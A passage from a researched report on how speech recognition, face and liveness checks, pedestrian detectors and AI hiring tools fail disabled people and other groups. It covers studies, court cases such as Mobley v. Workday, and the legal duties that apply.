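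Another advantage of rules, which Arkansas apparently didn't use, is that a state can run a new formula on the records of everyone already in a programme and see who would lose hours before it cuts anyone's care. Nobody can test a nurse's future judgement this way. If a quarter of people would lose more than ten hours a week, officials could ask nurses to visit a sample of them and check whether they needed less help. They could also leave everyone's hours alone until any appeal was over. The state would then pay for some care that people didn't need, but it would prevent bed sores in people who did need the care.

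## Trained models that fail to recognise disabled people

Somebody wrote Uber's two-minute limit, and anyone who knew about it could object to it. A trained model can exclude disabled people without containing any such rule or learning from prejudiced decisions. A model that screens job applicants may copy past employers' preferences, but a speech-to-text model learns from recordings and transcripts, which contain no decisions about whom to turn away. It can still fail people who speak differently from most of those in the recordings.

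### How a good average hides failures

Developers usually train a model by adjusting it to reduce its average error across all the examples. Suppose 1,000 people use a system and 10 of them belong to a rare group. The system gets 99 percent of the other 990 right, but only half of the group:

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \frac{0.99 \times 990 + 0.50 \times 10}{1000} \approx 98.5\%$$

The 10 people in the group suffer a third of all the errors, but making the system perfect for them would raise overall accuracy by only half a point. The developer could gain about as much by raising everyone else's accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent, which may well be easier because there are far more examples to learn from.

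Developers can make this worse before training starts. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017), Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Canada, explains that people who prepare data often remove unusual cases as "noise", and that disabled people differ from the norm by definition. Filters for suspicious behaviour have a similar effect. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) gives the example of software that uses the time people take over a task to separate genuine workers from spammers. Someone using a screen reader or magnifier may take an unusual amount of time and look like a spammer.

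*Outlier bias*, a conference abstract, uses the term for harm caused by a model's inability to handle exceptions. Most research on biased software has looked for systematic errors against a group, but outliers may have little in common except that few people like them appear in the model's training data.

### Why disability is harder to check than race or sex

A developer can protect a small group by making errors on its members count for more during training, but only if the developer knows who belongs to the group. If each member of the group in the example counted ten times, eliminating those errors would raise the weighted score by 4.6 points, compared with half a point without the weighting.

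Many people do not disclose a disability, often for good reason. In *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, Moura (2022) warns that detailed data about people's disabilities can expose them to discrimination. Privacy laws also limit what researchers can collect. The University of Illinois's Speech Accessibility Project gathers recordings from people with speech disabilities, but state laws currently prevent it from recruiting anyone in Illinois, Texas or Washington.

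Disability categories are also blurred. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) quotes a paper's remark that disability "resists fitting into neat arrangements". For example, some people who stutter avoid words they expect to get stuck on, according to *Cripping AI* (2026), so a recording of them may sound fluent. A system that works well for blind people may also be useless to someone with a tremor, although both would count as disabled in a company's statistics.

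Splitting the results by disability helps only if each group has enough people. If a system gets 5 out of 10 people right, its true accuracy for people like them could plausibly be from about 19 to 81 percent. With 50 right out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 40 to 60 percent. Few test sets include 100 people with the same uncommon condition, and its severity may vary greatly among them.

### Speech recognition

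Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{extra words}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

Good speech recognition systems have error rates below 5 percent on typical speech. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on eight people with dysarthria, which is unclear speech caused by poor control of the muscles used in speaking. The speakers had cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nerves that control movement. They read 732 phrases and sentences of at least three words.

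| Severity of dysarthria | Speakers | Word error rate, best to worst service | Transcripts with no errors | Transcripts at the 100% error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% to 7.6% | 87% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% to 31.6% | 43% | 5% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% to 68.8% | 10% | 28% |

Even the best service would make at least five errors, on average, in a ten-word request from a speaker with severe dysarthria. An average error rate across all three groups would be close to the rate for hardly any of these speakers. Within the severe group alone, the services' average error rate was 49 percent for one man and 78 percent for another.

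Eight people are too few to establish error rates for everyone with dysarthria, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced some of the models tested. But the pattern held for every service. Models that can draw on a broad knowledge of language did no better than ordinary speech recognition on severe dysarthria. Telling OpenAI's GPT-4o to transcribe the English word for word cut its error rate from 60 to 53 percent, mainly because it stopped switching to other languages.

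Stuttering causes different errors. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, ran 11 openly available models on 3,430 clips of people who stutter. The best model had a word error rate of 13.9 percent, measured against what the speakers meant to say. It was most accurate on drawn-out sounds and least accurate on repeated fragments and phrases. When one speaker repeated "the" several times before "therapy", the model produced "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat."

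One model was best at transcribing the words speakers intended, and another was best at recording every repetition. Someone dictating an email will usually want the software to leave repetitions out, while a speech therapist may need them. *Cripping AI* objects to captioning systems that delete stuttered words by default, because the speaker may not want software to edit their speech without permission.

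Error rates can also fail to reflect how much harm a mistake does. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, give two wrong transcripts of "how do you spell exercise". "How to spell exercise" counts as two errors but keeps the meaning, while "how do you feel exercise" has only one wrong word and makes little sense. Some systems also invent text that nobody said. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) reports that studies have found this happens more often to people who stutter or have aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. An invented sentence can be worse than a garbled one because a reader may not notice the error.

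People whose speech an automated phone line cannot recognise may be unable to report a fault or reach their bank unless the company also offers a keypad menu, text chat or a human operator. An operator may also struggle to understand a caller with severe dysarthria, but can ask them to repeat a word and get used to their speech during the call.

#### What more recordings improved

Speech recognition improved more slowly for people with dysarthria than for people with typical speech. Zheng and colleagues report that between 2008 and 2023 the lowest error rates fell by a factor of five for typical speech but only three for dysarthric speech. The ratio of dysarthric to typical error rates therefore grew by two-thirds. One cause was a lack of data. When the Speech Accessibility Project began, the largest database of atypical speech had 16 speakers, all with cerebral palsy. By September 2025 about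 2,000 people had sent the project recordings.

The 2025 challenge gave research teams recordings from this collection and tested their systems on speakers who were not in the training data. The full set contained about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. Of the existing models that the organisers tried without further training, the best was a version of OpenAI's Whisper, with a word error rate of 17.8 percent. The winning team reduced this to 8.1 percent. If errors fell at random, the share of ten-word sentences with no mistakes would rise from about 14 to 43 percent. Errors tend to cluster, so both shares are probably higher in practice.

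The teams also used other techniques, such as cutting long recordings into sentences, so the data does not account for all of the improvement. An earlier study, the Speech Accessibility Project's *Automatic speech recognition learned to understand people with Parkinson's disease* (2024), better isolates the data's effect. It reports that a model trained on such speech was 30 percent more accurate on new recordings than a control model without that training. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) also reports that Microsoft's speech service improved by 18 to 60 percent, depending on the speaker's disability, after the company used the project's recordings.

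People with Parkinson's disease supplied nearly three-quarters of the challenge's training data, but the top five systems cut errors less for them than for people with ALS (about 41 percent versus 56 percent). Recordings of people with one condition may therefore help people with another. The final test set had too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke to analyse separately, and results still varied widely between individuals. More data has clearly helped, but the challenge doesn't show that it is enough for systems to recognise severely dysarthric speech reliably.

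Making a model work better for a small group need not make it worse for everyone else. In *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026), a model given further training only on stuttered speech made fewer errors on both stuttered and fluent speech than one trained further on a mixture of the two. The researchers suspect that adding fluent speech diluted the examples of stuttering. This is one experiment in one language, and they call for further investigation.

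People whose speech general models still fail to recognise can train a model on their own voice. Personal models substantially reduced errors in Google's Project Euphonia, according to *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026). The speaker has to record many phrases first, which can be tiring for someone with a muscle condition. A personal model on someone's phone also won't help if their bank's phone line uses a different model.

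### Face and liveness checks

Speech recognition often fails by getting people's words wrong, while a failed face check can lock them out altogether. In late 2024, the campaign group Face Equality International surveyed people with facial differences, such as scars, birthmarks and unusually shaped jaws. In its report, *Facial recognition and the facial difference community*, 12 percent of those who had used automated passport gates said the gates never worked for them, and only 27 percent said they always did. For bank apps and similar secure apps, 14 percent said face recognition never worked and 21 percent said it always did.

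People who have had trouble are more likely to answer such a survey, and the group did not question people without facial differences for comparison. Passport gates also fail many other travellers. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how much worse the technology works for people with facial differences, but they show that some of them cannot rely on it.

Most of the failures people described had a fallback, though not always a good one. A traveller whom the gate rejects can see a border officer, but one respondent dreaded this because officers tended to comment on her face or ask what had happened to it. A bank had to contact its head office to turn off face recognition for a locked-out customer. Another person had given up on face recognition in banking apps and could not use fingerprint recognition either. In *Failures in Face Recognition*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argues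 that engineers should consider a wider range of faces, but also that people need backup systems that are easy to use.

More photographs of people with facial differences might improve face matching, although the survey could not test this. But some respondents' faces change as they heal or as their condition comes and goes. A model trained on photographs of thousands of other people could still fail to match one person's swollen face to last year's passport photograph.

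#### Customers who could not blink

Even a perfectly accurate blink detector would have rejected Pragya Prasun, who survived an acid attack that left her unable to blink. When she tried to open an account at a branch of the Indian bank ICICI in July 2023, staff insisted that she blink for a "live photograph", according to NDTV's *How Acid Attack Survivor's KYC Struggle Led To Top Court's Landmark Verdict*. This was a liveness check, which is meant to prove that a living person, rather than a picture, is in front of the camera.

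She and other survivors took the matter to court. The Supreme Court of India's *Pragya Prasun and Others v. Union of India and Others* (2025) records that survivors had been unable to open bank accounts or buy SIM cards. The court heard their case together with one brought by Amar Jain, who is blind. Digital identity checks in India may ask customers to line up their face with a camera or read out a code that flashes on the screen. A blind person usually needs help with this, but Jain said a bank could reject an applicant for being prompted.

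India's central bank replied that its rules did not require blinking and that bank officials could ask other questions to establish that a customer was alive. If so, staff at Prasun's bank could have done that. As with Uber's refund cap, having a person at the counter did not help because that person treated the standard procedure as compulsory.

On 30 April 2025 the court told the authorities to provide other ways to pass the liveness check, accept thumbprints and keep a paper-based process available. It also ordered regular accessibility audits and required companies to include blind people when testing new apps. A designated official must be able to overrule an automated rejection. The Reserve Bank of India also changed its rules in 2025 to bar liveness checks from excluding people "with special needs" and to require officers to record why they reject an application. Examining those records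 could show whether banks are obeying the rule.

A human override is useful only if the customer can reach it. *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read*, a commentary on online age checks, notes that the usual fallback is to upload an identity document. A blind person then has to centre the document in a frame they cannot see, and someone with a tremor may find it hard to hold the phone still. A helpline or a branch visit would be slower for most people but more useful to these customers.

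### Pedestrians whom driving software misreads

When a driverless car misreads a pedestrian, the pedestrian may have no time to act, whereas a customer who fails a face check can at least complain. The car has no driver to brake, and remote staff are unlikely to react quickly enough. The pedestrian also never agreed to use the system.

The best-known example is a friend of Treviranus, called Adam in her 2017 article, who has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He moves faster than most people on foot, looks over his shoulder and does not follow a straight line. When he reaches a junction, well-meaning strangers sometimes misread what he is doing, grab the wheelchair, turn it round and push him back onto the pavement. Treviranus predicted that machines would be no better at recognising what he was doing.

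Moura describes a researcher showing a driving model images of a friend who moves in this way. The model did not recognise the friend as a person and indicated that the car should drive on, into the wheelchair. Moura calls this evidence anecdotal. *Disability as an AI Outlier*, a short note on the learning website 1Cademy, adds that later models, trained to recognise wheelchair users, chose to hit the friend with "greater confidence" because they predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards.

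That addition is second-hand, and neither account includes the models' names or the number of times the researcher ran the test. The story is still useful because it describes two separate mistakes. The first model failed to detect a person, while the later ones supposedly detected a wheelchair user but predicted the wrong direction of travel. Training on more pictures of wheelchairs could correct the first mistake but leave the second in place, or make it worse if everyone in the pictures is moving forwards.

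#### What later studies found

Later work suggests that detection is fixable, at least for wheelchairs. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers in a Montréal car park and labelled more than 28,000 images. They trained seven detection models on part of the footage and tested them on the rest. They scored the models out of 100 for finding each kind of pedestrian and drawing an accurate box around them. The model with the best overall score got 72 for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 44 for pedestrians without mobility aids and 9 for people with canes.

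Wheelchair users were thus easier to detect than other pedestrians once the models had seen enough examples. The distinctive shape of a wheelchair probably helped. Similarly, a respondent in the Face Equality survey noticed that a photo app sorted pictures of his face more accurately than other people's, probably because of his birthmark.

Canes are thin, and the models often labelled people carrying them as ordinary pedestrians. A car that made this mistake would still detect somebody in the road, but it might overestimate how fast they can cross. More footage may not help much if the cane covers only a few pixels.

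The volunteers were graduate students who took turns using three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. None used a mobility aid in everyday life, so the footage poorly represents the variety of real users. The camera stood on a four-metre pole rather than on a car. The experiment tested whether models could find and follow people, not whether they could predict where someone like Adam would go next.

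Many well-known driving datasets, including Waymo's public one, do not label pedestrians' mobility aids, so researchers can use them to calculate how often a model misses pedestrians in general, but not how often it misses wheelchair users. Where labels exist for other traits, such as age, they can reveal large gaps. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found a 20 percent higher miss rate for children than for adults.

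Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* that hiding a pedestrian's lower-body joints reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head. The study was not about disabled pedestrians, but the same effect might apply to them because a wheelchair or walker can hide the legs.

None of these experiments tested a commercial robotaxi. Driverless cars may combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and a car can stop for an obstacle without knowing what it is. We therefore cannot infer from the camera results how often a robotaxi would endanger a wheelchair user. To find out, a company could film many disabled people crossing roads in their usual ways, including backwards, and compare the paths its software predicts with the paths they take. It should report the worst results as well as the average, and use a closed track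 or simulation for dangerous cases.

### When recognition helps disabled people

The same technologies also help disabled people. Automatic captions let many deaf people follow a meeting without booking an interpreter, and image descriptions can tell a blind person what is in a photograph. For some people who cannot use their hands, voice control is the only practical way to operate a computer. Removing speech recognition because it fails some speakers would take automatic captions and voice control away from others who rely on them.

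Researchers are also trying to recognise disability to accommodate it. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) uses heat-sensing cameras to detect people with limited mobility at traffic lights, so that the lights could give them longer to cross. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026), Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues want vehicles to identify a passenger's type of wheelchair so that the vehicle's design can suit it. Their models did well on clear images but worse on very blurred ones. A mistake could be serious if a future robotaxi relied on the result to secure the chair.

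An aid can be worth having even when it makes many mistakes. For a deaf person at a lecture, captions with one wrong word in ten are much better than no captions, and she can ask about a sentence that makes no sense. The same error rate would be much less acceptable in a phone system that customers had to get through to speak to someone at their bank. But aids can still fail some of the people who need them. If a lecturer stutters and the captions leave out or invent words, the deaf listener loses part of the lecture.

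## Job applicants screened by software

Software that screens job applicants, unlike a speech recogniser, may learn from recruiters' past decisions. Recruiters were making biased decisions long before they used software.

### How recruiters treat matched applications

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2021), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names, a relative gap of about 9 percent. They also contacted applicants over 40 less often, by 0.6 points, according to the research network J-PAL. Contact rates for men and women did not differ significantly on average.

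The racial gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about one company in seven would treat Black names at least as well as white ones. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, a difference that was not visible in the average.

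Disabled applicants seem to face a larger gap. For *The Disability Employment Puzzle* (2018), Ameri, Schur and colleagues applied for 6,016 accounting jobs. A third of the cover letters mentioned a spinal cord injury, a third Asperger's syndrome and a third no disability. Neither condition was likely to affect the work, but employers showed interest 26 percent less often when the letter mentioned either one.

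That gap was concentrated among experienced applicants and private companies with fewer than 15 employees, which the ADA does not cover. This is some evidence that the law restrains larger employers, though small companies differ from them in other ways. Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe reviewed 69 experiments on disability and hiring and found that results varied considerably.

### How software picks up old preferences

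An employer that wants software to predict which applicants are worth interviewing can most easily train it on its own past decisions. If recruiters hired 20 of every 100 suitable applicants with unbroken work histories, but only 10 of every 100 equally suitable ones with a gap, a model that fits those records well will give people with gaps half the score. The model has learned the recruiters' preferences, but it will still appear accurate in the developer's tests because they compare its predictions with the recruiters' decisions, not with applicants' ability to do the job.

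Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool marked down women's CVs because it was trained on a decade of hiring data in which men were the majority, according to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*. Software can similarly disadvantage disabled applicants by marking down CVs with employment gaps.

An employer could instead train the model to predict how well people do the job. That is a better target, but the employer has performance records only for people it hired, and managers' appraisals may be biased too.

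A language model can favour some applicants without being trained on hiring records. Its developer first trains it to predict text from sources such as books and websites, which contain many assumptions about who does which job. The developer then trains it further on selected examples and feedback, a stage called post-training, so that it follows instructions and respects certain norms. When a recruiter pastes in two CVs and asks which is better, the answer can reflect what the model learned at either stage.

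### CVs that mention a disability

*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko et al., 2024) describes a well-known early test. The researchers added disability-related honours, such as an award and a scholarship, to an existing CV and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to rank the new version against the original. The new CV only added to the old one, so it should have won every time, but GPT-4 put it first in only about a quarter of 60 trials. A version of GPT-4 with instructions to avoid ableism put it first 37 times. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the test used only one person's CV, so the results may not hold for other applicants.

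*The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) reports later tests in which language models still consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability over otherwise identical candidates who disclosed one. The models were also less likely to choose candidates who declined to answer, so declining did not fully protect applicants. Employers often collect this information for diversity programmes, and the obvious remedy is to withhold it from the model.

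Bias can also show up in how a model describes someone. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) ran six models through 2,820 hiring scenarios and looked for harms such as treating a disabled candidate as an inspiration or a token. Some of these harms increased sharply when the candidate also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste.

The broadest test is by Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They gave 29 models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5, pairs of CVs for 177 occupations. Each CV stated the candidate's sex and race, and whether they reported a disability. The table compares the 20 post-trained models with a pooled estimate from experiments on human employers.

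| Candidate | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more positive responses | Chosen 13% more often |
| Black, compared with white | 32% fewer | Chosen 9% more often |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | Chosen 6% less often |

Between two equally qualified candidates, the models' preferences amount to picking a woman over a man about 53 times in 100, and a disabled candidate over a non-disabled one 48 or 49 times.

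The comparison with humans is rough, because the models had to choose one of two people, while an employer can contact both or neither. It also depends on which human experiments are used. Kline found a gap of 9 percent for race and Ameri found one of 26 percent for disability, both much smaller than the pooled figures. Even so, the models penalised disabled candidates less than the employers in Ameri's experiment did, and they tended to favour the racial group that employers disfavoured.

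Ten comparisons of models before and after post-training help explain where these preferences come from. Post-training multiplied the advantages for women and Black candidates by about five and the disability penalty by two and a half. But before post-training the models hardly responded to anything in the CVs, and post-training also multiplied the effect of qualifications by three to four and a half. Disability therefore mattered less relative to qualifications after post-training, although the paper's title rather obscures this.

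Wang and colleagues suspect that disabled candidates fare worse because post-training data covers disability less. They examined the safety-related examples used to train Olmo 3, a model whose developer publishes its training data. Examples supporting disabled people's equal standing were 34 percent rarer than those about gender and 40 percent rarer than those about race. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one family of models, and nobody has yet shown that adding such examples removes the penalty.

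### Why audits of race and sex disagree

Other audits have had mixed results. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 CVs, and it gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025) found negligible bias in answers to benchmark questions but much more in advice on negotiating a salary.

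For their own audit, Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public CVs, varying the apparent sex and ethnicity, and asked five older models to estimate a salary for each version. On average, every model gave the male versions salaries about 1 to 3 percent higher. On a salary of $60,000, that is roughly $600 to $1,700 a year. Differences by ethnicity were less consistent.

Some of the gap came from wording the researchers had added, such as "technical lead" in the male versions and "people manager" in the female versions. When both versions had the same wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they were told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they were told to act as a senior expert.

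These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models were doing different tasks. An employer could prefer to hire women and still pay them less. Likewise, a model that picks women more often may also suggest lower salaries for them, which a test of only one task would not show.

A model's hiring decisions also depend on the prompt. An and colleagues (2024) found that acceptance rates varied across 820 wordings of a request to write a hiring email. Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions not to discriminate stopped working when the prompt included realistic context. An auditor using a short, simple prompt might therefore miss discrimination that occurs in an employer's real system.

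The way a CV conveys race or sex may also change the result. A name only hints at either. Wang and colleagues stated race outright, which real CVs seldom do. This explicit statement may have triggered whatever the models had learned in post-training about treating groups fairly.

An employer therefore cannot rely on a published audit of the model it uses. The newest models in these audits are already more than a year old. The employer needs to test its own prompt on its own vacancies and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

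Testing only broad groups can miss disparities. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an audit of a partly automated public employment service, based on about 497,000 records of candidates matched with vacancies. The overall results looked equal, but the audit found disparities at particular ages and salary levels and for people who belonged to more than one group.

### Interviews conducted by AI

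An employer can learn more about an applicant from an interview than from a CV, which should reduce the need to guess from group membership. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested AI interviewers in an experiment covering 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. A computer randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The voice agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and the applicant's test scores before deciding whom to hire.

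Recruiters made offers to 9.73 percent of applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70 percent of those assigned to a human. Applicants assigned to the AI were also more likely to start work and to stay at least a month. In a survey, 3.30 percent of them reported discrimination because of their gender, compared with 5.98 percent of those assigned to a human. When applicants could choose, 78 percent picked the AI.

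The experiment is good evidence that AI can conduct this kind of interview well, but people made all the hiring decisions, so it doesn't show that AI would choose employees fairly. The fall in reported discrimination is based on applicants' impressions, and some applicants may not expect a machine to be sexist. Recruiters gave higher scores to AI interviews than to their own, which could mean that the AI drew out better answers or that recruiters judged more leniently when they had not met the applicant. The better retention points towards the first explanation, and Jabarian and Henkel reported in 2026 that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

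After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm that had supplied the data. The firm had no say over the analysis or publication.

About 5 percent of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical difficulties in 7 percent of cases. The agent converts speech into text before replying, so it would probably fail much more often for people with severe dysarthria. An employer could avoid excluding them by giving everyone the choice of a human interviewer, as in one arm of the experiment.

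AI interviews might help people whose CVs look weak. In *Better Together* (2025), recruiters who saw a report of an AI interview chose candidates with lower CV scores but stronger skills, as judged by the AI. This could help someone with a long gap in employment. But only 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants invited to the interview completed it, and the method cannot help people who drop out because they find it inaccessible.

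### The case against Workday

A major legal test of screening software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells it. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that employers rejected him every time, sometimes within hours (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

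His record is striking but proves little by itself. The plaintiffs say that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of success, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be

$$\left(1-\frac{27}{356}\right)^{100} \approx 0.0004$$

or roughly one in 2,700. With so many people applying, plenty would have a record like Mobley's without any discrimination, especially if they sought competitive jobs. The plaintiffs need to show that the software treats people like him worse than similar applicants.

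One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match from "strong" to "low". The plaintiffs also allege that Workday's tools learn from employers' existing workforces and so reproduce their biases. Workday denies this and told Fortune (2025) that its tools are "not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics".

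Even if that is true, the tools could still use proxies. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Another plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that hiring tools may infer health problems from employment gaps or medical leave, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective action. Lin reasoned that whether Workday's system disadvantages older people is the same question for all of them, however much weight each employer gives the system's ratings.

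In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law and accepted that Workday could be directly liable as the employers' agent. A vendor could therefore be held responsible for its software even though its customers do the hiring. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in the same month the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, which deprived the plaintiffs of a useful source of evidence. As in the dispute over Uber's cancellation figures, critics cannot see the best evidence, which the company holds.

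More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and in September the plaintiffs also asked to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined.

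Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is the right comparison, but these outcomes are too crude a measure to show much, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Comparing how often similar older and younger applicants got interviews at the two groups would be more informative. Workday says the data disclosed in the case do not include age, though graduation dates might serve as a rough substitute. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

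### A deaf employee's complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The other prominent dispute concerns disability accommodation as well as scoring. In March 2025 the ACLU filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman identified as D.K., who worked for the software company Intuit. When she applied for promotion to a seasonal management job, Intuit had her take a video interview on HireVue's platform. She says Intuit refused her request for a human captioner, then rejected her and advised her to practise "active listening".

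The ACLU argues that automated speech recognition works worse for deaf people and for speakers of some dialects, so the software could have marked the applicant down for how she spoke. Intuit and HireVue deny the allegations, and HireVue says that Intuit did not use its AI assessment in this interview. If HireVue is right, the complaint about biased scoring would fail but the complaint about captions would not, because an employer must make reasonable accommodations whether a person or a machine assesses the interview. An agency complaint is a request for an investigation, so the allegations remain unproven.

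### When one vendor serves many employers

Someone whom a prejudiced recruiter rejects can try another company, where the recruiter may be fairer. This is less useful if the next company uses the same software. Suppose a suitable applicant applies to *n* employers, each of which has a probability *p* of wrongly screening people like her out. The chance that all of them do so is

$$p^n \quad \text{if they judge independently, but} \quad p \quad \text{if they share one verdict}$$

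If ten employers each wrongly rejected 20 percent of suitable applicants and made their decisions independently, about one suitable applicant in ten million would be rejected by all ten. If they all used the same software's verdict, one in five would be. The employers make the same total number of mistakes in both cases, but with shared software the mistakes all fall on the same people.

Human recruiters share many prejudices, so their decisions are not independent. Employers that use the same software may still judge an applicant differently. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, but that customers choose which features to switch on. Its skills ratings also depend on the job advertisement, so one applicant may get different ratings for different jobs.

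An employer may not reduce bias much by switching vendors. Wang and colleagues found that every model with post-training favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates, whereas Kline and colleagues found large differences between human employers. The models varied more on disability, and some favoured disabled candidates. A disabled applicant might therefore do better with one vendor's model than another's, but she usually can't choose the model or find out which one an employer uses.

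As with Uber's waiting fee, one change could correct an error for everybody. But employers may never notice the error, because they rarely learn how well a rejected applicant would have done. To find such errors, they could interview a few rejected applicants at random. If every employer did this for 5 percent of the people its software turned down, someone rejected ten times would have a 40 percent chance of at least one interview. Interviewing would take more time, but employers would also find good applicants whom their software had rejected.

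### Which legal duties apply now

US law has no exemption for software. Federal statutes still ban employment discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, and the ADA requires employers to accommodate disabled applicants. But the federal government has become less willing to pursue disparate impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump directed agencies to give them low priority under Executive Order 14281. The EEOC had supported Mobley in his lawsuit but later deleted its guidance on assessing the adverse impact of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

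The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the federal employment guidelines went further in the same direction. Applicants can still sue, as Mobley has, but they now have to find their own lawyers and experts, and a person who receives an automated rejection seldom knows enough to start a case.

Some states and cities have added rules. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. The bias audit compares results by sex and race but not by disability, so a tool that rejected every applicant with an employment gap could pass. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller found the city's enforcement of the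 law inadequate.

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk, so vendors will have to manage the risk of bias and design their systems for human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported in July. Existing European discrimination law applies in the meantime.

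## Human and algorithmic decisions compared in lending, bail and health care

Employers rarely learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, and lenders and judges have much the same problem. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, and a judge never finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. These missing outcomes make human mistakes hard to count. They also affect software, because a model trained on approved borrowers or released defendants has no outcomes for anyone else.

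Economists have found ways to work around the problem, so studies of lending and bail provide some of the best measurements of how people and software compare. Most of the systems they studied date from the 2010s or earlier, and some were only lists of questions with points attached, so the results don't apply directly to current language models.

### Mortgages and pandemic loans

Researchers can get around the problem by studying loans on which the lender loses little if the borrower defaults. In the United States, the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee many mortgages, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures others. Lenders therefore have little reason to charge one borrower more for these mortgages than another who is equally risky.

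*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers still paid significantly higher interest rates on these loans than other borrowers of equal risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with large minority populations. It estimated the cost at more than $450 million a year.

They also compared traditional lenders with "fintech" lenders, which handle applications mostly online. On mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, fintech lenders' racial gaps were about as large as those of traditional lenders. Their gaps were smaller on FHA mortgages issued between 2009 and 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

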